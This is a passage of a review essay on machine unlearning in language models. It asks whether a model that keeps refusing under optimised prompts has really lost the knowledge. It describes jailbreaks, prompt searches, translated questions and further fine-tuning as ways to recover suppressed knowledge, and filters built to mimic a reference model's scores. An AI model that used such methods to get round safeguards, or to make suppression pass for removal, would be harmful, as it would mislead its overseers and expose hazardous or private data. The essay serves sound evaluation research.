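# Whether refusal under adversarial prompting shows that an unlearned language model no longer holds the knowledge

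## Unlearning, refusal and optimised prompts

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned, without training a new model from scratch. For a large language model (a system that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text), that part might be a private person's address, the plot of a novel or specialist knowledge about viruses. Researchers call the data whose influence should be removed the forget set, and the data whose influence should stay the retain set. They call the resulting model the unlearned model, whether or not the unlearning succeeded.

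Testers mostly check whether unlearning has worked by asking the model questions. They also run automated searches for inputs that might bring back the lost answers. It is not obvious that a model has forgotten the knowledge just because it still declines to answer after these tests.

### Why developers unlearn

Privacy was the original motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand the deletion of their personal data, and California has a privacy law with a similar purpose. A model that memorised somebody's social security number from a web page can repeat it to strangers. Copyright is another motive. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

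Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, start instead from hazardous knowledge. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts that get round the refusal (jailbreaks). A model without the knowledge could not reveal it even after a successful jailbreak. This argument holds only if unlearning removes the knowledge. If unlearning only makes the refusal harder to get round, it is a stronger version of the usual safeguard, and a jailbreak could still expose the knowledge.

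Retraining the model on the retain set alone would settle whether it still holds the knowledge, but few developers will do this for each deletion request because it takes so much computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) report that Meta's Llama2-7b originally took over 184,000 hours of processor time to train, while their unlearning method took about one hour.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several aims that are all called unlearning. The aim of exact unlearning is a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set. The aim of approximate unlearning is a statistical limit on the forget set's remaining influence, with definitions close to those of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a system's behaviour depends very little on any single record. Heuristic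 unlearning has a looser aim, which is a model that refuses to generate content from the forget set.

The standard for both exact and approximate unlearning is a reference model that never saw the forget set, which is independent of the unlearned model's replies. Under the heuristic aim, refusal is the goal, so persistent refusal counts as success by definition and doesn't show whether the model meets the stricter aims. In practice, the boundaries between these aims are not sharp. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) say in *Negative Preference Optimization* that they want a model that behaves like a retrained one, but Feng and colleagues cite their method as an example of heuristic unlearning.

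### What the methods train a model to do

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve recent methods into three families, according to whether the training targets the model's predictions, its internal activations or its replies.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training shows the model a text, measures how low a probability the model gave the actual next word (the loss), and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to make the loss on the forget set larger. If p is the probability the model gives to a forget-set answer, gradient ascent minimises log p, averaged over the forget set. Because log p has no lower bound, the updates keep lowering p however small it becomes. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its output turned into gibberish.

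Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), puts in a floor. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, NPO minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. This quantity cannot go below zero, and it flattens out once p is far below p₀, so answers that the model has already lost stop driving the changes. With β close to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues report more sensible output than gradient ascent gives, although Fan and colleagues still find that methods of this family often forget too much and break the model's writing on forget-set topics.

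Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside their benchmark, works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks one random direction at the start. When the model reads forget-set text, training pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a large vector in that direction. On retain-set text, training keeps the activations close to those of the frozen copy. The later layers then receive input they cannot easily process, but only on forbidden topics. In a small test with optimised prompts, the treated model produced gibberish where the original gave the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it.

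Only the last family aims at refusal. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, pair each forget-set question with one of about a hundred ways of saying "I do not know the answer", and then train the model on those pairs in the ordinary way, together with the retain set. Nothing in this training acts directly on the true answer. It becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse replies, goes a little further when developers adapt it to unlearning: the refusal is the better reply and the true answer the worse one, so training pushes the two apart. (NPO is DPO with the better reply left out.)

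Unlearning can also produce fluent, false answers instead of gibberish or refusal. Eldan and Russinovich took the text of the Harry Potter books, swapped its distinctive terms for generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), and recorded what the original model predicted next in the altered passages. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books and marked down every word that this training had made more likely. Then they trained the model to make the resulting generic predictions on the unaltered text. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model describes "a British actor, writer, and director". *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) prints another reply, which states that no book series called "Harry Potter" exists.

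A refusal is one of several possible outputs, and which one a tester sees depends heavily on the method. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intent. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, meaning that the weights should no longer carry the information. They class RMU, refusal training and training on false answers as suppression, which leaves the knowledge in place and controls the output. On their reading, the family that produces refusals by design was therefore not intended to remove knowledge. However, they also review findings that many methods intended for removal may work like suppression in practice.

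### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence about unlearning comes from a few standard tests. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, so that the questions themselves would not be hazardous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. It also covers MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, on which a good unlearning method should lower the model's score only slightly.

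| Model | WMDP, biology | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

If we assume, crudely, that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, a score of 63.7% means that Zephyr-7B knew about 52% of the biology answers before treatment, and 31.2% means that it still knew about 8% afterwards. Li and colleagues describe the treated scores as near random, which is fair, but 31.2% is still above the 25% expected from blind guessing. The biology part has a little under 1,300 questions, so luck alone would typically move the score by only a point or so.

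The scoring also ignores what the model would write. The tester looks at the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer, so even a model that would refuse in conversation gets a score. A model can therefore refuse in conversation and still score well on WMDP, or score poorly without refusing. Fan and colleagues argue that multiple-choice accuracy gives a narrow view of unlearning and often overstates its success. Researchers still use WMDP; for example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with RMU.

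Nobody knows exactly where a model learned the biology that WMDP tests. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of them. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, a model could have learned about them only from the training set, and training a reference model on just the remaining authors takes little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field.

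The TOFU benchmark's main score, forget quality, is based on the probabilities a model gives to answers, not on how many it gets right. For each question in the forget set, the tester calculates a ratio between the probabilities the model gives to several false answers and the probability it gives to a reworded version of the true one. For example, the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and one false answer gives her genre as romance. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios could come from the same distribution as the reference model's, and its p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means that the two models are easy to tell apart, so the unlearning has left a trace. A high value means only that the test found no difference, and the smallest forget set has just 40 questions, which makes a difference harder to detect. None of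 the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including "I do not know" training, scored above 0.05 on that set.

This score uses probabilities, so it can detect a model that declines to answer but still gives the truth a higher probability than the alternatives. Maini and colleagues had this case in mind when they asked how anyone could know that a model has lost information about a person if it abstains whenever that person comes up.

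In the third test, Who Is Harry Potter, Eldan and Russinovich used 300 prompts that invite the model to show familiarity with the books. They graded the completions, giving most weight to names and details unique to the series. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 over 120 training steps. This score has no chance level to compare it with, and the original test had no reference model. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) later reused 250 of the prompts with automated adversarial prompting and added a model that had not been trained on the books for comparison. Eldan and Russinovich had already found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" appearing in a list of fictional schools, and they warned that tests based on prompts might miss more adversarial ways of extracting the information.

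### Optimised prompts

An optimised prompt is an input found by an automated search for whatever makes a model give a particular answer. The search generates candidate strings, scores each by how probable it makes the target answer, and alters the best ones to produce new candidates. Because the score ignores meaning and grammar, the resulting string may look like nothing a person would type. Some searches look for a single string that works when placed before many different questions, and the tester then tries it on questions not used in the search. Others optimise numerical vectors, known as soft prompts, that need not correspond to real words.

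An optimised prompt, which is found by search, differs from a paraphrase, which asks the same thing in other words to check whether the unlearning depended on one phrasing. It also differs from a hand-written prompt, which rests on someone's guess about where the unlearning might be weak. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) has an example of each of these last two kinds, hand-written and optimised, both on the Harry Potter model. When asked about the characters in Russian, the model answered correctly. A search found a short, ungrammatical string that names Harry Potter and roughly hints at a quotation about bravery, and with it the model produced a line of Dumbledore's. A person might well have asked for such a quotation, but would be unlikely to use those words. The search needs the target answer from the start, because it could not score candidate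 prompts without it.

Suppose a model can state a harmless fact, that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A developer puts the fact in a forget set and applies one of the methods above, and the model then declines to give the year. It also declines when a tester rewords the question or asks in Russian, and even after a long search for a string that would make "1948" likely. Does the model still hold the year?

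## The argument for the proxy and what absence of knowledge means

Whether the model still holds the year depends on what "hold" means. Researchers who say it no longer does can mean at least three things: that the year does not come up in normal use, that no prompt can extract it, or that the weights no longer carry any information about it. Researchers often conflate these meanings. For example, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a system that has forgotten something should no longer "exhibit or retain" it, but a model can easily retain a fact without ever exhibiting it.

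### Three meanings of "absent"

A developer could measure absence in ordinary use by collecting the questions that people actually ask and counting how many of the replies give 1948. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe this kind of test as measuring how often a model reveals the information unintentionally. The result depends on the users as well as the model. If a school starts using the model for quizzes about the United Nations, the model may give 1948 more often even though its weights haven't changed.

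Absence under every possible prompt is a much stronger claim. Feng and colleagues set a similar standard when they describe the central goal of unlearning as a model that cannot generate any information from the forget set, whatever the format. No working language model could meet this standard literally, since a user can type "1948" and ask the model to repeat it. The claim makes sense only if it excludes prompts that already contain the answer, and those can be hard to identify.

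For absence from the weights, Deeb and Roger give an exact definition. They consider what would have happened if the fact itself had been different. Suppose that the true founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO) had been 1949. If an unlearning method really removes the fact, the weights it produces in that case should not differ in any predictable way from the weights it produces in ours. They may differ by chance, because training involves randomness, but they may not differ because of the year. In symbols:

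I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the set of weights after the original training, and U is the unlearning process. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether every book and web page gives the year as 1948 or 1949. A developer trains a model on them and then applies an unlearning method. Someone who did not see the toss receives the resulting weights and may do anything with them, including questioning the model, reading the numbers or training it further. She starts with exactly one bit of uncertainty about the year. She could have learned the year by asking the original model, so the original weights carry the full bit. If she can do no better than a coin toss after the unlearning, the mutual information is zero and the method has removed the fact. If she can name the right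 year nine times out of ten, at least 0.53 bits remain.

Under this definition, methods that make the true answer less likely can leave the knowledge in the weights. Suppose a model is asked to choose between 1948 and 1949, and gradient ascent has trained it to avoid whichever year is true. Someone who knows this can take the year the model didn't choose. Even if the model gets every such question wrong, its weights still carry the full bit of information about which year is true. This is one reason to judge an unlearned model against a reference model, which would pick each year about half the time, rather than against a score of zero.

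Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions whose answers nobody could guess in practice. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, so a model can rule it out without having kept anything from the forget set. But general knowledge barely helps in choosing between 1948 and 1949.

A developer cannot calculate the mutual information directly, because that would take many training runs in worlds with different facts, and developers have only one world and usually one model. Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others. For the unlearning methods they tested, this recovered most of the lost accuracy. High accuracy on the facts left out of retraining means that the weights must carry information about them. Accuracy close to chance is weaker evidence that the information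 is gone, and Deeb and Roger conclude from it only that the mutual information is "probably low".

If the weights carry no information about the year, nobody who doesn't already know it can write a prompt that brings it out more often than guessing would, and ordinary users will see it only by luck. The reverse does not hold. An unusual prompt may bring out the year even if ordinary users never see it. If no prompt brings it out, it may still be in the weights, where someone could recover it by training the model further.

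### Knowledge that the model can rebuild

The WHO celebrated its 75th anniversary in 2023. A model that has lost the founding year but kept this fact can still work it out by subtracting 75 from 2023. If the WHO had been founded in 1949, the anniversary would have fallen in 2024, so the model's weights still depend on the founding year through the anniversary. By the strict definition, the developer has not removed the founding year until she has also removed the anniversary and every other fact that determines the year.

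Deeb and Roger exclude such cases from their tests by using facts that nobody could realistically guess, even with all the other facts and the rest of the training data. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it leaves out much of what developers would most like to unlearn. Barez and colleagues worry mainly about capabilities, which they distinguish from knowledge of particular facts. A capability arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, and each piece may be harmless. Their example is a model that rebuilds security exploits from basic programming concepts. The developer cannot put those concepts in the forget set without ruining the model as a programming assistant, so they stay in the retain set and the capability may survive.

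Full retraining does not solve this problem either. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe a developer who retrains a model from scratch without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. A user then gives the model that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about the person's health. The retrained model is a reference model in the strictest sense, and by definition it is free of the removed records' influence, but retraining fails if the aim was to stop users from learning about the person's health.

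The same example shows that the prompt can supply part of the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues connect this with what Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning", in which a prompt reintroduces the forgotten knowledge and the model behaves as though it had never lost it. If a user pastes in an encyclopedia entry on the WHO and the model copies the year from it, hardly anyone would say that the model had held the year. If the user pastes in a speech from the 75th anniversary, the model adds only the subtraction. Other prompts might supply a hint that would be useless to a model without some relevant knowledge. These cases lie on a scale with no natural point at which the answer stops coming from the prompt and starts coming from the weights.

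A reference model is also only as clear a standard as the choice of forget set behind it, and that choice can be difficult. Bogen and colleagues discuss an image model that should forget Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him that the developer can find would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. She could also delete everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but that would remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose.

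### The argument from the worst case

None of these meanings tells a tester what to do on a given afternoon with a given model. Optimised prompts are attractive because they seem to offer a short cut, and the reasoning behind them goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can list all the contexts in which people will use a model.
2. An automated search looks for the worst context, the one in which the model is most likely to give the answer.
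3. The model cannot leak more in ordinary use than it does in the worst context.
4. So a model that withstands the search is safe in all contexts.

Parts of this argument often appear in print. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, test their unlearning method with seven kinds of adversarial question, including role play, changed wording and questions asked in reverse. They use the test to evaluate robustness under attack and to "simulate diverse real-world queries". The test uses ready-made types of question rather than a search, but the inference is the same. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) presents adversarial prompts as a more meaningful test than ordinary questions, because ordinary questions cannot show whether someone could still recover the information with a carefully constructed prompt. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a model has lost the information if the carefully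 constructed prompts also fail.

*REBEL* (2026), which describes a search for prompts that expose hidden knowledge, states that if unlearning truly removes knowledge, no prompt should reliably bring it out. This principle is sound as long as the prompt does not supply the answer, and it follows that a prompt which does reliably bring the knowledge out counts against removal. The argument for the proxy instead infers that knowledge has been removed because prompts fail to bring it out, which the principle does not support.

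CAP itself is a good counterexample, because it is one of the most successful unlearning methods by the standard of the tests, yet it leaves the main model's weights unchanged. A second, much smaller model reads each question and writes a short text to go in front of it, which steers the main model away from the forbidden topic. With CAP, Zephyr-7B scores 24.8% on the biology questions of WMDP, no better than blind guessing. RMU, which does change the weights, left the same model at 31.2%. Wang and colleagues also report that CAP holds up better than its rivals under the adversarial questions, and they describe the result as "deep unlearning". But they also list as an advantage of CAP that switching off the small model brings the knowledge back in full.

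### Where the argument breaks

Nobody can list all the contexts, but this is as much a problem for the search as for any other test. Deeb and Roger point out that nobody can try every jailbreak, so some may succeed even where others have failed. In practice, testers try very few contexts. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models that read both images and text, includes a robustness study that keeps the forgotten item fixed and changes only the context. The changes include placing the same irrelevant news passage before every question and rewording each question in three ways. This is a reasonable check on whether the forgetting depends on one exact phrasing, but it covers a tiny sample of what people might type.

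An automated search tests more inputs, but it can find the worst context only among those it can vary. Many searches add a short string to a fixed question and don't cover long conversations, pasted documents or requests in another language unless someone builds that in. Even short strings are too numerous to check. Zephyr-7B, one of the models that Feng and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 words and word fragments, which allows about 10^90 strings of twenty. A good search doesn't need to try them all, but it can get stuck on a string that is only better than similar ones. The result also depends on how the tester recognises success. A search that counts only answers containing "1948" would miss a prompt that makes the model answer "three years after the end of the Second World War".

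The claim about the worst context is simply correct. Let L(x) be the probability that the model's reply to a prompt x gives the year away. The average of L over the prompts that people really type cannot exceed the largest value that L takes on any prompt:

average of L(x) in real use ≤ maximum of L(x) over all prompts

The search, however, does not produce this maximum. It produces the best prompt it happened to find, for which

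L(best prompt found) ≤ maximum of L(x) over all prompts

Both quantities lie below the same unknown maximum, but this does not determine which is larger. Suppose a long search finds nothing, so L is zero for every string it tried, but the model gives the year to one in five people who ask in Russian. If 2% of the questions about the WHO are in Russian, the leak rate in ordinary use is 0.4%, which is higher than the rate for any string in the search. A failed search puts no upper limit on the maximum, so it puts none on the leak rate in ordinary use.

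A successful search shows that the maximum is at least as high as the value it found. It is little evidence of how often ordinary users will see the answer, because they may never type anything like the string in question. Deeb and Roger compare tests by the question each can answer. For a sample of attacks, that question is "Are some of these attacks successful?", which is about all the test can settle.

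Even a search that is sure to find the prompt most likely to elicit the answer would not save the argument if it could use any input. Some inputs contain the answer, so nearly every capable model, including one that never learned the fact, can be made to give it with probability close to 1. The tester has to restrict the search for its result to mean anything, and must then show that the restriction has not excluded prompts that would elicit knowledge the model still holds.

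### What a random sample can bound

A tester who wants to limit leaks in ordinary use can measure them more directly by drawing 1,000 prompts at random from real use and checking the replies. If the leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so a tester who sees no leaks can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is at most about 0.3%.

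A popular model answers a great many questions, and a leak rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 leaks over ten million queries of the same kind. That would hardly matter if the leaked fact were a founding year, but it would do serious harm if it were somebody's home address. To bring the limit down to ten leaks in ten million queries, the tester would need about three million prompts without a single leak.

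The calculation also holds only if the prompts are a random sample of real use, real use stays the same afterwards, and the tester recognises leaks when they occur and runs the model as users will. Deployed models often choose at random among the likely words, but in many tests, including the study of image-and-text models just described, the tester takes the single most probable word at each step. Ren and colleagues report the objection that this makes tests too lenient, because a model can give a high probability to an answer it was meant to forget without producing it in the one reply the tester sees.

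Optimised prompts do not meet these conditions. Nobody knows how likely a user is to type any of them, so a thousand failed optimised prompts cannot set an upper limit on the leak rate. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* reports an attack success rate, the fraction of replies to adversarial prompts that a grading model scores above 0.2 for leakage. This rate is useful for comparing two unlearned models under the same attack, but it applies to the attacker's prompts, not to ordinary questions. Feng and colleagues recommend designing tests around how future users will interact with a model, which a random sample of real prompts does almost by construction.

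Random samples of prompts reveal very little about people who are trying hard to get the information. Such people are rare, so a sample of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of theirs. If one of them finds a prompt that works and posts it online, the leak rate measured from the sample no longer applies. Developers who worry about deliberate misuse therefore have good reason to search for such prompts. A search can find a weakness they would otherwise have missed, though it can't show that there are none.

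### How far a passed test should change one's mind

A failed search bounds nothing, but it may still be evidence. If searches usually succeed on models that have merely suppressed their knowledge, then a model that withstands one is more likely to have lost it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let r be the probability of removal before the test, a the share of truly unlearned models that pass, and s the share of suppressed models that pass. After a pass, the probability of removal is

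r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·s)

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that an unlearning method removes the knowledge in one case out of five (r = 0.2), and that models which have lost the knowledge pass 95% of the time. The other 5% fail because they guess correctly or because the optimised prompt supplies the answer. The result then depends almost entirely on s.

| Suppressed models that pass | Probability of removal after a pass | Probability of removal after a leak |
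|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.01 |

If half of all suppressed models withstand the search, a pass raises the probability of removal only from 0.20 to 0.32, so suppression is still about twice as likely as removal. If only one suppressed model in twenty withstands it, the probability rises to 0.83. If suppressed models pass as often as truly unlearned ones, a pass leaves the probability at 0.20. A leak is strong evidence against removal in every row except the top one. Feng and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in tests of whether a model has memorised a text, where a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present but a negative one "remains inconclusive".

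Running more searches helps only if they fail for different reasons. In the row for 50%, five independent passes would raise the probability of removal to 0.86. But if one search misses the knowledge because it covers only short English strings, four more searches of the same kind will probably miss it too, and five passes then provide little more evidence than one.

A tester therefore needs to know s, the probability that a model passes the search if it still holds the knowledge, and publications rarely report it. A tester could estimate s by running the same search on models that certainly still hold the knowledge. CAP would do, since it leaves the weights unchanged, so the probability of removal is zero however many tests it passes. The estimate would still apply only to that type of suppression. Deeb and Roger mention that RMU resisted many automated attacks but failed against hand-written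 ones, so a low s for one method and one kind of search may not carry over to another.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression can sometimes serve as well as removal. Many people can reach a model only through a web page or an app, where they can type prompts and read replies but cannot see or change the weights. If no prompt available to them brings the knowledge out, it makes no practical difference to them whether the weights still carry it. Ren and colleagues argue that in many deployments it may be enough for a model not to reproduce the knowledge under expected conditions of use, and that developers can prefer suppression to removal where it meets their needs.

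Suppression also has advantages. Barez and colleagues note that a model without any detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might be worse at spotting and avoiding them, so good safeguards may need some of the knowledge that developers want to delete. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about filters that check a model's output, since a filter needs information about what Spiderman looks like in order to block him. A developer can also reverse suppression if it blocks too much and, if the model still runs on her own servers, tighten it when someone reports a leak.

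For a hosted model, reliable suppression is enough, but a failed search for leaks doesn't establish even that. A developer who relies on suppression still needs to estimate how often the model leaks the knowledge in ordinary use, which she can do from a random sample. She also needs some idea of how well her searches detect weaknesses that exist. The advantage of hosting the model is that she may be able to correct a mistake later.

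This advantage disappears once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads a model that relies on CAP can run it without the small model that writes the steering texts, and it still has all the knowledge. If the suppression is in the weights, users can train the model further. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of additional training, even on harmless and unrelated text, restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. They see the same danger in services that let customers train a hosted model on their own data without access to the weights. Resistance to prompts is the wrong standard in both cases, because users have a stronger tool than prompts. Feng and colleagues cite a finding by Che and colleagues that attacks by further training tend to succeed at least as often as attacks by prompting.

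Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal. Bogen and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether Article 17 of the GDPR applies to trained models at all, although machine-learning researchers often assume that it does. If a law did require a company to remove the influence of someone's data, a model that declines to mention the person would probably not comply, because the request may not concern what the model tells users. Even full compliance might not keep the person's details out of the model's replies. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

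Barez and colleagues add that deletion is yes or no in law, while the methods for checking it can give only probabilities. Mutual information is also a matter of degree, so an unlearning method might leave half a bit of information about the WHO's founding year in the weights, and no statute specifies whether that counts as deleted.

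## What a refusal shows about what a model knows

When a model refuses to give the WHO's founding year, the refusal may or may not show that it lacks this knowledge. That depends on how a reference model, which never saw the year, would respond to the same question. It might also refuse, but it might instead guess or state a made-up year with full confidence. If models without the knowledge usually guess, a refusal is poor evidence that the knowledge is missing.

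### How an ignorant model answers

Researchers disagree about what refusal shows about unlearning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, hold that a model which never trained on the forget set is "highly unlikely to give template responses" to questions about it. On their view, making a model give stock refusals moves it further from this reference model. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, expect a well-tuned chat model to decline or admit ignorance when it has no answer, so they treat refusal as a sign that unlearning has worked.

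Sun and colleagues did not train a reference model to check this, and their own results give some reason for doubt. They asked an untreated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct open questions about ten people from Wikipedia, and it never refused. Yet it got only 74% of multiple-choice questions about the same people right, and only 49% for one pair of people. The model clearly had gaps in its knowledge and seems to have answered the open questions anyway. It may still behave differently with a name it has never seen, which is closer to the case that matters here.

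How a model responds to a question it can't answer probably depends largely on how the developer trained it. A language model without any chat training continues the text, so if asked for a year it will usually give one. A TOFU reference model has trained on at least 3,600 confident answers about fictional authors, with no refusals among them, and will probably make something up about an author who was not in its training data. A commercial chat model may well decline if its developers rewarded "I don't know" answers. So comparing an unlearned model with a reference model is only fair if their training was the same apart from the material to be forgotten and the unlearning itself.

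### Recognising a topic without knowing the answer

Suppose a model answers questions about 180 of TOFU's invented authors and declines every question about the other 20. The 20 differ from the rest only in that the developer put them in the forget set. The model must have some information about who they are to decline so selectively. A reference model lacks that information and would treat their names like any other unfamiliar names.

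A tester can check whether the model recognises the twenty authors by making up a few more after training. If the model invents biographies for the new authors but declines to discuss the twenty, it has recognised the twenty. If it declines to discuss either group, it is behaving as a cautious model that knew nothing about any of them would, but that doesn't prove it knows nothing.

A model can recognise a topic without knowing the answer. A receptionist told not to discuss a certain guest has to recognise the guest's name, but she doesn't need to know his room number. In the terms of the coin toss, let F be whether the WHO's founding year is in the forget set, and Y the year itself. A refusal that appears only on this question is evidence that the model carries information about F, but the model may carry a full bit of information about Y or none.

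### Refusals from models with unchanged weights

The clearest evidence that a refusal does not show missing knowledge comes from systems that leave the model unchanged and control what reaches the user. CAP steers the model with added text. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a system that refuses outright. It sorts the forget set into groups of similar questions, uses a language model to write a short refusal rule for each group, and then discards the questions. When a new question resembles one of the groups, the system prompts the model with the three closest rules to check whether any applies. If one does, the user gets a refusal.

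Pan and Wang tested this on TOFU's smallest forget set. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the refusal rate was 0.975, or 39 of 40 questions. A guardrail classifier, a single trained layer on top of the frozen model that sorts questions into forbidden and allowed, reached 1.000. But the Llama model in these runs had never been trained on TOFU, so it had no knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors to suppress.

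They then trained a copy of the model on all 200 authors, so that it did have the knowledge, and used it to write the answers. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much the wording of a reply overlaps with the true answer.

| System (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 40 forget-set questions) | Refusal rate | Overlap with the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors, no rules | not reported | 0.188 |
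| Trained on the authors, no rules | not reported | 0.980 |
| Never trained on the authors, with ICCU | 0.975 | no answers generated |
| Trained on the authors, with ICCU | 0.975 | 0.012 to 0.023 |

Refusal depends only on whether a question matches a rule, so the refusal rate is the same whether or not the answering model has learned about the authors. Pan and Wang say that the knowledge stays in the weights. In one version of the system, the model writes an answer as if there were no rules, and the software replaces it with "I don't know" before the user sees it.

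The overlap scores do distinguish the refusing system from a model without the knowledge, but only if the tester has a reference model. A model with no knowledge of the authors scores 0.188, presumably because even a wrong answer repeats words from the question, and the refusing system scores far lower. A tester who looked only for the lowest overlap would rate a filtered model that retains all the knowledge above a model that has none.

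Chance-level accuracy can be just as misleading. On WMDP's biology questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 69.7% without the rules and about 26% with them, which is about what blind guessing would score. In the version where the model judges the rules and answers in one step, the guesses come from the software, which draws one of the four letters at random whenever a rule applies.

The same experiments show how closely refusals track recognition. When Pan and Wang translated the 40 questions into Russian, the guardrail classifier's refusal rate fell from 1.000 to 0.200. The classifier failed to recognise the authors in Russian, although the model's knowledge had not changed. ICCU matches questions by meaning, using multilingual software, and refused all 40 translated questions. It also withstood two common kinds of jailbreak, with refusal rates of 0.950 and 1.000. A tester who saw only these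 ICCU results could reasonably call the forgetting robust.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues built a system that makes a model appear to lack knowledge without changing its weights. A classifier flags questions about the forget set, and the system adds noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words of those questions, so the model responds to a garbled input. They adjust the strength of the noise until the model's scores are close to those they would expect from a reference model, which for multiple choice can mean the scores from random guessing. They report applying the method to 100 models, the largest with 236 billion parameters.

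This case is harder for a tester than ICCU, because the system is designed to match the reference model's scores and avoids the stock refusals that would reveal it. It was not meant to remove anything from the weights. Liu and colleagues call their aim "weak unlearning" and assume that users can send prompts and see outputs but cannot access the weights.

A developer knows whether a model has a filter, but an outside tester who sees only the replies may mistake the filter for unlearning. Refusal training can also teach the model itself to recognise a topic and decline, so that the refusal comes from the weights. The replies may then look exactly the same as those from a filtered model, but the tester has no filter to switch off.

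### Refusals as traces

Selective refusals can also reveal what the developer wanted to hide. With TOFU's largest forget set, ICCU refused 92.5% of the questions about forgotten authors and 0.6% of those about the rest. If someone asked equally many questions about each of the 200 authors, about 94% of the refusals would concern the forgotten twenty. Researchers reported this kind of leak in September 2026. It could itself harm a person who has asked a company to delete her data, because the model's refusal to give her address suggests that she asked to have it removed. A reference model would not reveal her request.

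### Attempts to separate forgetting from refusal

Sun and colleagues try to get refusal as a by-product of forgetting. They distinguish unlearning from what they call obfuscation, which buries a fact under false alternatives and leaves the fact itself in place. Their test is the model's uncertainty. After true unlearning, the model should be as uncertain about the answer as a model that trained without the fact. They measure this by the entropy of the answer probabilities,

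H = −Σ p · ln p

where the sum runs over the possible answers. H is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer. With five options it reaches its maximum, ln 5 ≈ 1.61, when all five are equally likely.

The DF-MCQ method first has the model write twenty passages about the person it is meant to forget and turn them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. It then trains the model to give every option the same probability, so the developer doesn't need to know which one is correct. A second part of the training keeps the model's answers about 100 celebrities unchanged.

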